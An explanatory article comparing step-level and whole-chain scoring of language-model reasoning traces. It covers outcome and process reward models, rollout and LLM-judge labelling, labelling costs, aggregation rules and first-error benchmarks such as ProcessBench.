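# Step-level versus whole-chain evaluation of reasoning traces in language and vision-language models

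## What does it mean to score a reasoning trace by step or as a whole?

Large language models, and the vision-language models that take images as well as text, usually write out intermediate reasoning, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers score traces to pick the best of several attempts at a problem, to reward a model during training, or to find where an attempt went wrong. Step-level evaluation divides the trace into steps, usually sentences or paragraphs, and scores each one, while whole-chain evaluation gives the complete trace a single score.

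Take a shop that sells pens at three for 2 dollars, with 25% off, and ask a model what twelve pens cost. It writes:

1. Twelve pens make 4 packs.
2. Four packs cost 8 dollars.
3. 25% of 8 is 3.
4. Check: it is 2, so the price is 6 dollars.

The answer is right, although step 3 contains an error that step 4 corrects. Someone who only wants the price would be satisfied, but a teacher would mark step 3 wrong. Step-level scores can record both the correct answer and the error, while a single score for the trace has to combine them into one value.

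### Verifiers

A verifier is any model that scores reasoning, whether it was trained to do so or only prompted. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, built early verifiers for grade-school arithmetic. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from one model, the generator, labelled each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone, and trained a second model to predict that label from the problem and the solution. At test time they sampled 100 new solutions to each problem, ranked them with the verifier and returned the top one, a procedure called best-of-N selection (here, N = 100).

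An outcome reward model (ORM) is a verifier that learns from one label per solution. A process reward model (PRM) learns from labels on individual steps and scores each step. Both are called reward models because their scores can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from feedback on its own attempts. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained the best-known PRM on step labels from human annotators. Their paper, *Let's Verify Step by Step*, compares the two kinds of supervision on MATH, a dataset of hard mathematics problems.

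Verifiers also differ in whether they give reasons. A classifier outputs only a number, while a generative verifier writes out its checking before it gives a verdict. *StepWiser* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) sensibly counts a language model that answers with only a plus or minus sign as a classifier, because it gives no reasons. An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to assess a text. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) puts LLM judges and generative reward models under one heading, and the categories do overlap, since a prompted model that writes out its reasoning before a verdict belongs to both.

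### Labels, reading and output

Verifiers differ in how fine their training labels are, how much of the trace they read at once, and how fine their output is. These three properties vary independently, but the names ORM and PRM suggest a single scale from coarse to fine. Treating the three as one causes a good deal of confusion.

The ORM is the clearest example of this. Its label is a single bit that covers only the outcome, but its input is the problem and the full solution, including the steps, and it can output a prediction after every token (the word fragments that language models work in). Cobbe and colleagues compared a verifier that makes one prediction at the end of the solution with one that makes a prediction after every token. The token-by-token verifier learned more slowly but ended up better. They guessed that predicting throughout the solution pushes the model to judge the reasoning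 instead of memorising the answer. Lightman and colleagues also trained their ORM to predict after every token, then used only its prediction at the last token as the score.

An ORM reads every step of a trace, but it does not necessarily check every step. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) provides evidence that an ORM can make use of the steps. It found that an ORM trained on outcomes agreed more closely with labels for step correctness than with outcome labels. The paper cautions that this may be specific to school mathematics, where bad reasoning seldom reaches the right answer. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that their own verifiers often relied on coarse heuristics, because the verifiers stayed effective even when they were much smaller than the generator.

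Other systems also derive step-level labels or scores from whole-response labels. *AutoPSV* (2024) trains a verifier on outcomes, measures how much its confidence changes from each step to the next, and uses sharp drops to label steps. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also describes "implicit" PRMs, which are trained without step labels. An implicit PRM compares the probability that a model trained on whole-response labels assigns to a step with the probability that a reference copy of that model assigns to it. The step's score is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities.

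An evaluation can also do the opposite, with the judge reading the trace step by step but scoring it as a whole. In *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026), the judge model is prompted to check each step against four criteria and then give the whole trace four marks from 1 to 5. Anyone who saw only the marks would call this whole-chain evaluation, though the instructions alone might suggest that it is step-level.

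How much the verifier reads at once matters most for traces like the one about pens. The PRM of Lightman and colleagues processes the whole solution in one pass, but it predicts from left to right, so its score for step 3 depends only on the question and steps 1 to 3. Xiong and colleagues impose the same restriction by calling the verifier separately for each step, with the problem, the earlier steps and the new step as input. An LLM judge given the full trace has the correction in step 4 available when it scores step 3, and may not penalize the mistake.

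| Evaluator | Training label | What it reads | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-answer check | none, but needs a reference answer | the answer only | right or wrong |
| ORM | one per solution | problem and whole solution | one score (sometimes one per token) |
| PRM | one per step | each step and all before it | one score per step |
| Implicit PRM | one per solution | each step and all before it | one score per step |
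| Stepwise generative verifier | one per step | each step and all before it | a written check and a verdict per step |
| LLM judge with a whole-trace rubric | none for the task | problem and whole trace | one set of scores for the trace |

*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) formally treats outcome reward models (ORMs) as a special case of process reward models (PRMs). It defines a PRM as a function that divides a trace into segments and assigns each one a reward, so an ORM is a trivial PRM whose single segment is the whole trace. This definition correctly describes the models' outputs, but it doesn't account for how they are labeled or how they read the trace.

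The first row of the table needs defending because writers often conflate final-answer checks with ORMs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) introduces the ORM as a score for the complete response, but wrongly adds that for mathematics and code it reduces to exact-match verification. An exact-match check only compares the final answer, such as "6 dollars", with a reference, so it would pass a trace that ran "twelve pens, half of twelve is 6". An ORM scores the text of the solution without a reference answer, so it can be used on problems whose answers nobody has written down. Liu and colleagues separate rule-based checkers from reward models for much the same reason. The confusion probably arises because final-answer checks supply the ORM's training labels. Cobbe and colleagues recognised the drawback of these labels, which is that some solutions reach the right answer through flawed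 reasoning and the ORM is trained on them as if they were sound. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) makes the general point that outcome-only evaluation cannot distinguish a system that builds correct steps from one that exploits shortcuts. Whole-chain evaluation, in the proper sense, might be able to distinguish them.

### The training losses

The difference in labels is easiest to see in the quantities that training minimises. Let $y$ be 1 if a solution counts as correct and 0 if not, and let $r$ be the probability of correctness that the ORM assigns to it. For a solution of $K$ steps, let $y_i$ and $r_i$ be the label and the PRM's score for step $i$. Then

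$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORM}} = -\left[\,y\log r + (1-y)\log(1-r)\,\right]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PRM}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[\,y_i\log r_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-r_i)\,\right]$$

The step-level and whole-chain objectives are both cross-entropy losses. The penalty is near zero when the verifier's score is close to the label and grows without limit as the score approaches the opposite label. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) contrasts the two objectives for text, and *Athena* (2025) applies both unchanged to multimodal reasoning.

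Suppose an ORM gives the pens trace a score of 0.90. The answer is right, so $y = 1$ and the loss is $-\log 0.90$, or about 0.11. Suppose a PRM gives the four steps scores of 0.98, 0.97, 0.20 and 0.90, and the labels are 1, 1, 0 and 1. The loss is then 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.22 + 0.11, or about 0.38. Most of it comes from step 3, and training will push that step's score further down.

In the token-level ORM that Lambert describes, every token of a solution gets the outcome label, so even the tokens of the false step "25% of 8 is 3" are labelled "correct". Lightman and colleagues supervised their PRM only up to the first wrong step. This kept the comparison with outcome labels straightforward, because the PRM's only extra information was the location of the first mistake, but it also means that step 4 of the pens trace would have no label. Neither scheme has labels that mark where a model made a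 mistake and then fixed it.

### Where one step ends and the next begins

A trace is running text, so it has to be split into steps before each step can be scored. *TRACES* (2026) groups the usual methods into four kinds: splitting by token or sentence, splitting at a delimiter such as a blank line, splitting dynamically (at special markers or where the model's uncertainty shifts), and asking a model to split the text. It finds no consensus on what a step is. According to *PDCR* (2026), work on vision-language models uses similar methods, and simple rules are again the most common choice. Lightman and colleagues avoided the problem by fine-tuning their generator to write one step per line, which requires control of the model that writes the traces.

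According to *Reasoning Jury* (2026), the vast majority of published work splits traces into steps at blank lines. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) sampled 200 blank lines from each of two datasets and had three LLM judges vote on whether the reasoning changed direction there. It did in 33.5% of cases in one dataset and 28.0% in the other. Within a step, the judges found a change in only 2.5% and 1.0% of cases, respectively. Blank lines therefore split traces too often, since about two in three separate text that continues the same thought, but they seldom miss a change of direction.

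Xiong and colleagues show that splitting a trace too finely can leave a verifier with steps that assert nothing. In their example, a small model wrote "Similarly, for the second term, we have:", then a blank line, then an equation. Splitting at blank lines makes the introductory phrase its own step, which the verifier must then judge as correct or incorrect. To fix this, they gave a language model some rules (one purpose per chunk, a new chunk when the work enters a new phase), had it segment a set of traces, and fine-tuned the generator on the result so that it marks its own boundaries. The segmentation prompt in *AbductionBench* (2026) is similar in spirit. It keeps a trace's own step numbering where there is any, and otherwise treats each inferential move as a step.

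*Reasoning Jury* rejects segmentation by a model because a model divides the same long trace differently from one run to the next and may introduce unnoticed changes to the text. Hand-written rules can come close to a model's segmentation at a fraction of the cost. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested a parser that looks for transition words on 545 traces from one reasoning model, using GPT-5 Mini's segmentation as the reference. It found that 91.5% of the parser's segments matched the reference and nearly all the rest were too coarse. However, the parser needed a new list of transition words for each model, and the reference came from only one model.

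Dividing a trace into smaller segments makes each segment more likely to contain only one kind of mental process, but it also increases the annotation work. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) labelled segments by the kind of process they contain. On 100 traces, moving from paragraphs to sentences raised the share of segments with a single kind of process from 73.2% to 89.0%. It also raised the number of segments to annotate per trace from 111.7 to 182.3, or 1.63 times as many.

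The way a trace is split into steps can also affect results in less visible ways. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) split traces from four models at blank lines and had to exclude between 0% and 14% of them, depending on the model. Much of this happened because the prompt asked for each step on its own line but the segmenter looked for blank lines, so traces that followed the prompt exactly appeared to have only one step. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) used step-level rewards to train models to produce shorter traces, and the choice of step size affected the trained model. Sentence-sized steps gave shorter answers but noticeably lower accuracy, while the best results came from chunks of around 350 tokens, which don't follow the boundaries between thoughts. Some systems adapt the chunk size to each trace.

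If the writer of the pens trace had put steps 3 and 4 in one paragraph, the trace would have three steps, and the last would contain both a slip and its correction. A verifier could reasonably pass that step. Whether the first error is at step 3 therefore depends partly on how the trace is divided into steps, as well as on the reasoning.

### What a score can be about

Even once a trace has been divided into steps, "good step" can mean several things. In their survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) sort the criteria in use into four categories. Factuality means that a step's claims agree with the question and with outside facts; "the pens come in fours" would fail. Validity means that the step is correct given the question and the earlier steps; "25% of 8 is 3" fails. Coherence means that the earlier steps have established what the step relies on, so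 a trace that subtracts "the discount" before calculating one is incoherent. Utility means that the step raises the chance of reaching the right answer.

Validity and utility are the pair people most often confuse. "Twelve is divisible by six" is valid here but doesn't help find the price, while Step 3 is invalid but may do little harm if the model tends to catch such errors.

The usual way to measure utility makes the gap plain. From the end of step $i$, sample $M$ continuations and count how many reach the right answer:

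$$\hat{Q}_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} c_{ij}$$

where $c_{ij}$ is 1 if continuation $j$ succeeds and 0 if it fails. A label that comes from this count is a rollout label. Suppose 9 of 10 continuations succeed from the end of step 2, and 7 of 10 from the end of step 3. One common rule calls a step good if any continuation succeeds, and by that rule the false statement about 25% of 8 is a good step. Xiong and colleagues object that the rule cannot tell a step that lifts the success rate from 10% to 50% from one that lowers it from 60% to 55%. Among their alternatives is a rule based on the ratio of the new rate to the old, here 7/9 or 0.78, with the step counted bad if the ratio does not exceed a chosen threshold. That is better, but it is still utility. The number also depends on which model writes the continuations: a weaker one might never recover from step 3, and the step would be just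 as wrong either way.

Researchers use the term PRM both for verifiers that score a step's utility and for those that score its validity. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* defines the step reward as utility, the probability that the partial solution leads to a correct final answer. *VersaPRM* (2025) defines it as validity, whether the step is correct and follows from the steps before it. Liu and colleagues call the two kinds of labels "value-based" and "correctness-based". When comparing two PRMs, it helps to know which kind each was trained on before looking at any score.

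The human labels collected by Lightman and colleagues reflect both validity and utility. Annotators could mark a step positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step was correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and a positive step also made progress towards the solution. Counting neutral steps as good therefore gives something close to a validity score, while counting them as bad requires steps to be useful as well.

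### From step scores to one score

Best-of-N selection needs one number per trace, so anyone who uses a PRM for it must choose an aggregation rule, the formula that turns step scores into a trace score. Four are common. Applied to the pens trace, with step scores of 0.98, 0.97, 0.20 and 0.90, they give:

| Rule | Formula | Pens trace |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | $\min_i r_i$ | 0.20 |
| Product | $\prod_i r_i$ | 0.17 |
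| Mean | $\frac{1}{K}\sum_i r_i$ | 0.76 |
| Last step | $r_K$ | 0.90 |

With a pass mark of 0.5, the trace fails under the minimum and the product but passes under the mean and the last step, even though the verifier is the same in every row. A second trace that ends in a wrong price might score 0.70 on each of its four steps. Its minimum, mean and last step are then all 0.70, and its product is 0.24. Best-of-2 selection between the two traces returns the wrong price if it uses the minimum or the product, and the right price if it uses the mean or the last step.

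Rules for combining step scores differ in what they count as a good trace. The minimum treats a trace as no better than its worst step. Lightman and colleagues chose the product because it can be read as a probability. If each score is the chance that a step is correct given that the earlier ones were, their product is the chance that every step is correct. The product also penalizes long solutions, a bias they acknowledge. Ten steps at 0.98 give 0.82, and fifty give 0.36, even if every step is correct. With the mean, by contrast, a fatal error barely lowers the score of a long trace. One step at 0.20 and forty-nine at 0.98 still average 0.96.

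The case for scoring a trace by its last step depends on what the step scores mean. If they estimate utility, the final score uses the whole trace to estimate whether the answer is right, so the PRM functions as an ORM. If they estimate validity, the last-step rule checks only the final inference and ignores the rest. *SPARE* (2025) notes that the minimum and the product are the common choices but uses the last step, citing more recent findings.

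Lightman and colleagues scored solutions by the product or the minimum of their step scores, counting neutral steps as either good or bad, and selected from 1,860 solutions per problem. All four combinations solved between 77.4% and 78.2% of the test problems, so the choice made little difference for that generator and those problems. They did not test the mean or the last step's score, the two rules that would still rate the chain highly despite step 3.

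## What do step labels cost, and how reliable are they?

A PRM needs a label for every step it learns from, while an ORM can be trained just by comparing each final answer with a reference answer. Researchers get step labels from human annotators, from sampled continuations of the trace, or from a language model acting as a judge, and some keep only the labels on which two of these sources agree. Producing a step label takes anything from a few lines of model output to a quarter of an hour of an expert's time, and the errors depend on the label's source.

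### Human annotators

Lightman and colleagues released the best-known set of human step labels, PRM800K, with their 2023 paper. It contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 model-written solutions to 12,000 problems from the MATH dataset. The labellers produced nearly 1.1 million labels, but the researchers dropped those used for quality checks and those from tasks a labeller could not complete.

The researchers collected the labels in two phases. In the first, labellers rated several alternative next steps at each point of a solution and could write their own if all of them were bad. This was slow, because many solutions drifted into long runs of reasonable steps that made little progress, and it produced only about 5% of the data. In the second phase, labellers received whole solutions and stopped at the first wrong step. The researchers chose solutions that ended in a wrong answer but that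 their current PRM rated highly, since the PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each of them. In a smaller simulation that used a large PRM in place of the human labellers, they estimated that this kind of selection makes labelling about 2.6 times as data-efficient as uniform sampling. Because of this selection, only 14% of the solutions in the dataset reach the right answer, although 73% of the steps are correct.

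To join the second phase, a labeller had to agree with the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions. The researchers then used hidden checks to remove people whose work got worse. Labellers saw the correct final answer but no worked solution, since seeing one might have biased them towards a particular method. A pass mark of 75% is not very strict for school-level competition problems, and harder problems have proved harder to label.

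*ProcessBench*, by Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), shows how hard it can be to label steps reliably. It contains 3,400 solutions to problems ranging from grade school to mathematical Olympiads. Annotators with doctoral-level training marked the earliest error in each solution, if there was one. They hesitated so often over the hard problems that the researchers gave them reference solutions. Three people marked each solution, and if they disagreed, up to two more joined until three gave the same answer. The researchers discarded the solutions that never got three matching answers, about 30% of the total. Among the rest, the first three annotators agreed on 95.9% of the error-free grade-school solutions but only 47.8% of the faulty ones from Omni-MATH, the hardest source. These figures overstate agreement because they exclude the discarded solutions. With those included, the first three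 annotators agreed on roughly 46% of all solutions.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest record of how long step labelling takes. It covers 200 solutions to recent Olympiad problems, most of them proofs. Its 52 annotators, 35 of whom had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, labelled 1,860 steps in more than 500 hours. An average solution took 90 minutes to grade and another 63 minutes to review, or about 16 minutes per step. At that pace, a dataset the size of PRM800K would take more than 200,000 hours, so one for Olympiad proofs is unlikely. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set for verifiers of answers to questions about images, offered its expert annotators 250 dollars an hour to judge whole responses. At that rate, each *Hard2Verify* solution would cost about 640 dollars to label, or nearly 70 dollars per step.

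Annotators also disagree outside mathematics. For *LSR-Ben* (2026), a test set of scientific and logical reasoning, three annotators with bachelor's degrees looked for the first wrong step in each trace. The project discarded about 15% of the data, and one of the three annotators still dissented on 8% to 28% of the remaining traces, depending on the field. *LSR-Ben* required only two matching labels, a looser rule than *ProcessBench*'s, so its lower discard rate doesn't mean that the task was easier.

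### Rollout labels

*Math-Shepherd* replaced human annotation with rollout labels. A language model, called the completer, writes eight continuations from each step. A hard label marks the step as good if at least one continuation reaches the correct answer, while a soft label is the fraction that do. *Math-Shepherd* labelled about 440,000 solutions this way with a 7-billion-parameter completer and found no substantial difference between verifiers trained on hard and soft labels.

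The researchers checked label quality against 160 steps from grade-school problems that they had labelled by hand. With four continuations per step from a larger completer, the hard labels matched the human ones 86% of the time. This is encouraging, but the small sample leaves a margin of error of about five points either way, and it covers only school arithmetic.

More oddly, accuracy fell when the completer wrote more than four continuations. *Math-Shepherd* suggests false positives as the cause, and the arithmetic supports this. If each continuation succeeds with probability $r$, the chance that a step gets a hard label of "good" from $N$ continuations is

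$$P(\text{good}) = 1-(1-r)^N$$

Suppose a step is wrong, but the completer recovers from it one time in ten. The step then gets a "good" label 34% of the time with four continuations, 57% with eight and 81% with sixteen, so adding continuations makes the label less reliable. Suppose instead that the step is correct, but the problem is so hard that the completer finishes it only one time in ten. With eight continuations, all of them fail 43% of the time, and the correct step gets a "bad" label. The success rate measures a step's utility rather than its validity, and it is the same in both cases, so no number of continuations can tell the two steps apart. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) starts from the same formula and concludes that "good" labels based on few successful continuations are the least reliable.

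In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran four completers on the *ProcessBench* solutions, with eight continuations per step. They flagged the first step from which every continuation failed and compared it with the first error that experts had marked. Flags that came too early were concentrated on questions that the completer rarely solved on its own. For the stronger of the models they describe, late flags were concentrated on questions that the model usually solved, because it could repair the mistake and carry on. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) also traces inflated step labels to continuations that reflect on an error and correct it. A better completer therefore produces fewer early flags but can produce more late ones.

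As a fix, Ding and colleagues propose dividing a step's success rate by the rate at which the completer solves the question from scratch, and capping the result at 1. If a weak completer solves a question 40% of the time and succeeds in three of eight continuations from a step, the raw score of 0.38 becomes 0.94. They also soften the labels on the two steps before a flagged error, because late flags usually fall close to the true mistake. The division partly corrects for a weak completer, but the label still measures how useful a step is for reaching the right answer.

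### What the continuations cost

Ding and colleagues note that a ten-step trace with eight continuations per step needs 80 completions. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, reduced the number of completions with an algorithm called OmegaPRM. A PRM needs labels only up to the first error, so the algorithm looks for that error by binary search.

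Take a ten-step trace that ends in a wrong answer and first goes wrong at step 7. The search proceeds as follows:

1. Sample eight continuations from the end of step 5. At least one is right, so the error lies in steps 6 to 10.
2. Sample eight from the end of step 8. None is right, so the error lies in steps 6 to 8.
3. Sample eight from the end of step 7. None is right, so it is step 6 or 7.
4. Sample eight from the end of step 6. At least one is right, so the first error is step 7.

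That makes 32 completions instead of 80. With $k$ continuations per test and $M$ steps, the number of completions grows as $k\log M$ instead of $kM$. Completions from later steps are shorter. If each completed trace has ten steps, like the original, the 80 completions contain 360 new steps, equivalent to 36 whole traces, and the 32 in this example contain 112, or about 11 traces. An outcome label for the same trace needs no new text.

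Luo and colleagues derive the search by assuming that every test is right, but a single test that is wrong by chance sends the search into the wrong half of the trace. They reduced this risk by dropping questions that were too easy or too hard for the completer. With the same amount of computation, OmegaPRM produced 15 million labels and step-by-step rollouts produced 200,000, a 75-fold gain. Binary search explains only part of this gain, because it needs a quarter as many completions as step-by-step rollouts when a trace is cut into 16 pieces, the number Luo and colleagues aimed for. The algorithm also stores its continuations in a tree and searches those for errors too, so text sampled for one label helps produce others.

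Both methods still need a reference answer, because a continuation counts as a success only if its answer matches. Rollouts can therefore supply step labels only for problems where outcome labels already took almost no work to produce.

### LLM judges

A language model can judge the steps of a solution without the reference answer. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues prompted a general model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, with the problem and the numbered paragraphs of a solution. The model wrote an analysis of each paragraph, stopped at the first error and concluded "Correct" or "Incorrect". One response labels a whole trace, so this method takes much less compute than generating 80 completions.

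Weaker judges err mostly by being too lenient. On the Omni-MATH part of *ProcessBench*, one such judge passed 90.9% of the sound solutions but located only 36.6% of the first errors, compared with 62.8% on grade-school problems. Pandit and colleagues found the same pattern in proofs, where GPT-4.1 accepted 98% of the correct steps but caught only 14% of the wrong ones. GPT-5, the best of the 29 verifiers they tested in 2025, accepted 94% and caught 79%. The quality of the labels therefore depends heavily on which model is the judge, and a "correct" label from a weak judge is little evidence that the step is right.

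### The comparison of label sources

*Math-Shepherd* and Luo and colleagues both reported that PRMs trained on their rollout labels selected better solutions than a PRM trained on PRM800K, which suggested that rollout labels were at least as good as human ones. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) also tested PRMs on finding errors and got a different result.

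They trained PRMs on labels from each source and tested them on best-of-8 selection across seven mathematics benchmarks and on *ProcessBench*, where the PRM must identify the first error in a solution or mark the solution as error-free. The *ProcessBench* score is an F1, the harmonic mean of two accuracies: the share of faulty solutions where the PRM identifies the exact first error, and the share of error-free solutions that it marks as such. The last two columns give these accuracies for Omni-MATH alone.

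| Source of training labels | Solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) | *ProcessBench* F1 | Omni-MATH errors located (%) | Omni-MATH sound solutions passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 | 4.0 | 95.0 |
| Rollouts, new data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 | 12.1 | 54.4 |
| LLM judge, new data | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 | 22.3 | 95.4 |
| Human, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 | 29.8 | 86.3 |

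The two tests rank the new rollout, judge and human labels in opposite orders. Human labels come last in selection and first in finding errors, with less than a third of the data. The differences in selection are small, though, and majority voting over the eight answers scored 66.2%, higher than every PRM in the table.

The fairest comparison is between the judge and the new rollouts, because they labelled the same 860,000 solutions. The PRM trained on rollouts rejected nearly half of the sound Omni-MATH solutions, as one would expect if completers often fail after correct steps on hard problems. The PRM trained on the judge's labels was as lenient as the judge. Some of PRM800K's advantage may come from its solutions rather than its labels, because the solutions came from another model, all answer MATH problems, and the researchers chose them to fool a PRM. Rollout labels gave the best F1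 on grade-school problems, at 74.0 against 68.2 for human labels and 60.9 for the judge's, so their weakness is mainly on harder problems.

### Agreement filtering

Zhang and colleagues then combined the two automatic sources, keeping a solution only if the rollouts and the judge agreed on where the first error was. This left about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A PRM trained on these was clearly better at finding errors than the one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as good as the one trained on all the judge's labels.

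With a larger set, the filter cut 3 million examples to 1.5 million. Hard and soft labels performed about equally before filtering, as *Math-Shepherd* had found, but hard labels were clearly better after filtering, at least on this data. Zhang and colleagues argue that soft labels give many correct steps a score below 1, which makes correct and incorrect steps harder to tell apart. They also tried requiring more of the eight continuations to succeed before a step was labeled "good", and every increase made the PRM worse. Luo and colleagues had found soft labels better than hard ones, with 70.1% accuracy on steps compared with 63.3%. They had not filtered their labels with a judge, so the better choice probably depends on how clean the labels are.

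Zhang and colleagues trained their final PRMs on filtered data. The smaller PRM, with 7 billion parameters, reached an F1 of 73.5 on *ProcessBench*, while the judge that helped filter its labels, which has ten times as many parameters, reached 61.2. A verifier can evidently learn to find errors better than the judge that helped label its data, if something else removes many of the judge's mistakes.

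The filter cannot catch a mistake that the completer and the judge both make, and here both models came from the same family. It probably also favours easy cases, as human filtering does. *ProcessBench* drops every solution on which experts can't agree, and they agree least on faulty solutions to hard problems. Filtering is also wasteful. If 40% of the data survives, each ten-step trace kept takes an average of 200 completions and 2.5 judge responses.

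| Label for a ten-step trace | Work per trace | Reference answer needed? | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-answer check | one comparison | yes | passes bad reasoning that ends well |
| Rollouts at every step | 80 completions | yes | passes errors the completer repairs; fails sound steps it cannot finish |
| Rollouts with binary search | about 32 completions | yes | the same, and one bad test misleads the search |
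| LLM judge | one written response | no | misses errors, above all on hard problems |
| Agreement of rollouts and judge | 80 completions and one response, before discards | yes | keeps mistakes that both make |
| Experts, Olympiad proofs | about 2.5 hours | no, but it helps | disagreement over where the first error is |

### Why best-of-N scores can hide poor step judgement

The reversal in the comparison table led Zhang and colleagues to examine best-of-N selection. Selection counts as a success whenever the chosen answer is right, but models sometimes reach right answers through wrong steps. A PRM that correctly marks down such a solution may therefore score lower than one that misses the error.

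Zhang and colleagues collected the *ProcessBench* solutions that had right answers but wrong steps, and measured how often each PRM located the error. The PRM trained on PRM800K located it in 38.2% of cases, averaged over the four sources of problems. The one trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s labels located it in only 3.8%, yet the two scored within a point of each other in best-of-8 selection. Every open PRM they tested was below 50%, except the two they released themselves.

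Their results also include an even starker case, in which two 72-billion-parameter verifiers performed almost equally in best-of-8 selection but very differently on *ProcessBench*. In selection, an ORM reached 68.9% and their own PRM reached 69.3%. On *ProcessBench*, where they had the ORM score each solution one prefix at a time, the ORM had an F1 of 38.9 and the PRM 78.3.

Tuning a PRM for selection may even turn it into something like an ORM. When a PRM scores a solution by its lowest-scoring step, that step may be the last one, which usually states the answer, and the intermediate steps then have no effect on the score. This happened in more than 40% of solutions for four of the open PRMs, but much less often for the two PRMs trained on filtered labels.

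Zhang and colleagues also compared rules for aggregating step scores. They recommend using the last step's score for PRMs trained on rollout labels, whose scores estimate utility, and the product or minimum of the step scores for PRMs trained on human or judge labels. Their evidence is mixed. They report a clear advantage for the last step across several rollout-trained PRMs, but the product did slightly or clearly better for three such PRMs in their detailed results, in one case by 64.9% to 63.1%.

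### Whole-chain labels without a reference answer

Whole-chain labels take little work only when the answer can be checked automatically. A proof has no short answer to compare, so someone has to read it. Lightman and colleagues point out that judging a solution then amounts to finding its first mistake. The reader checks each step until they find an error or reach the end, so marking the first error takes about as much work as judging the whole proof. Labels for the steps after the first error take extra work. Pandit and colleagues collected these as well, counting every step that builds on a mistake as wrong, and then derived the verdict on each solution from its step labels.

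Whole-trace verdicts also take time to collect. For *OSReward* (2026), a test set for verifiers of agents that operate computers, three annotators independently watched a step-by-step replay of each run, and each gave one verdict with written reasons. Annotation and review took roughly 800 hours. Annotators can also disagree about a single verdict. For *Multimodal RewardBench*, three experts gave a yes-or-no judgment of whether each response was correct, including its intermediate reasoning. At first, all three agreed on only 61% of responses. Better instructions raised this to 75%.

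Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that these costs will rise as traces get longer. They add that when tasks approach the limits of expert ability, human evaluators may need help from models to find the errors. Pandit and colleagues already let their annotators consult language models, so even experts may miss some of the errors that the models miss.

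## How well does each method find the first mistake?

Researchers can test a verifier by asking it to find the first wrong step in a solution and comparing its answer with the step experts marked. This test is harder than best-of-N selection, where a verifier can succeed without identifying any particular mistake. Researchers can also use it to directly compare having a model evaluate the whole trace in one pass with having the same model check each step in a separate call.

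### The first-error task

The standard test is *ProcessBench*, a set of 3,400 expert-labelled solutions from Zheng and colleagues. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions to problems from GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic), MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Because the models split their text into paragraphs very unevenly, the researchers had another model redo the breaks so that each numbered paragraph held one complete step. DeltaBench is a similar test for long traces, and VisualProcessBench is one for questions about images.

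The verifier receives the problem and the numbered steps, and returns the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if it finds none. Wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misapplied concepts and missing justifications all count as errors. Steps after the first error don't count, because it's debatable whether they are correct. If a solution derives $x = 2$ where $x$ should be 3, the algebra that follows may be valid even though it uses the wrong value. For the pens trace, the right output is 3, even though step 4 corrects the error.

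The score is the F1 defined earlier. With $A_s$ for the accuracy on sound solutions and $A_f$ for the accuracy on faulty ones, it is

$$F_1 = \frac{2A_sA_f}{A_s+A_f}$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of error-free solutions a verifier accepts and the share of first errors it locates, so it is low if either share is low. A verifier that accepts every solution scores 0, and naming a step one too late earns no credit. On the Olympiad problems, Qwen2.5-32B, run once per solution, accepted 90.0% of the error-free solutions but located only 22.4% of the first errors. Its F1 was 35.9, while the plain average of the two shares is 56.2.

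The prompted judges described earlier look for the first mistake in one pass over the whole trace, so an output that identifies a step doesn't mean that they checked the steps separately.

Even within one pass, the form of the question affects how well a model finds the first error. Pandit and colleagues asked 23 models to identify the first error in Olympiad solutions, then asked the same models to judge every step and took the first one marked "incorrect". The second format raised GPT-5's F1 from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 52.5 to 62.8, but lowered that of Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, from 45.2 to 33.6. Twelve models improved and 11 got worse. Pandit and colleagues suspect that labelling every step makes a model inspect the solution more closely, which helps only if the model can judge the steps correctly.

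### ProcessBench scores since 2024

When *ProcessBench* appeared in December 2024, the PRM from *Math-Shepherd* had an average F1 of 31.5, GPT-4o had 61.9, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini had 87.9. Much smaller models have since caught up with GPT-4o. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured 65.9 for Qwen3-8B with the standard prompt and 69.9 with a prompt that told it to be more critical. Llama-3.3-70B, an older model almost nine times the size, scored 58.6 with the standard prompt.

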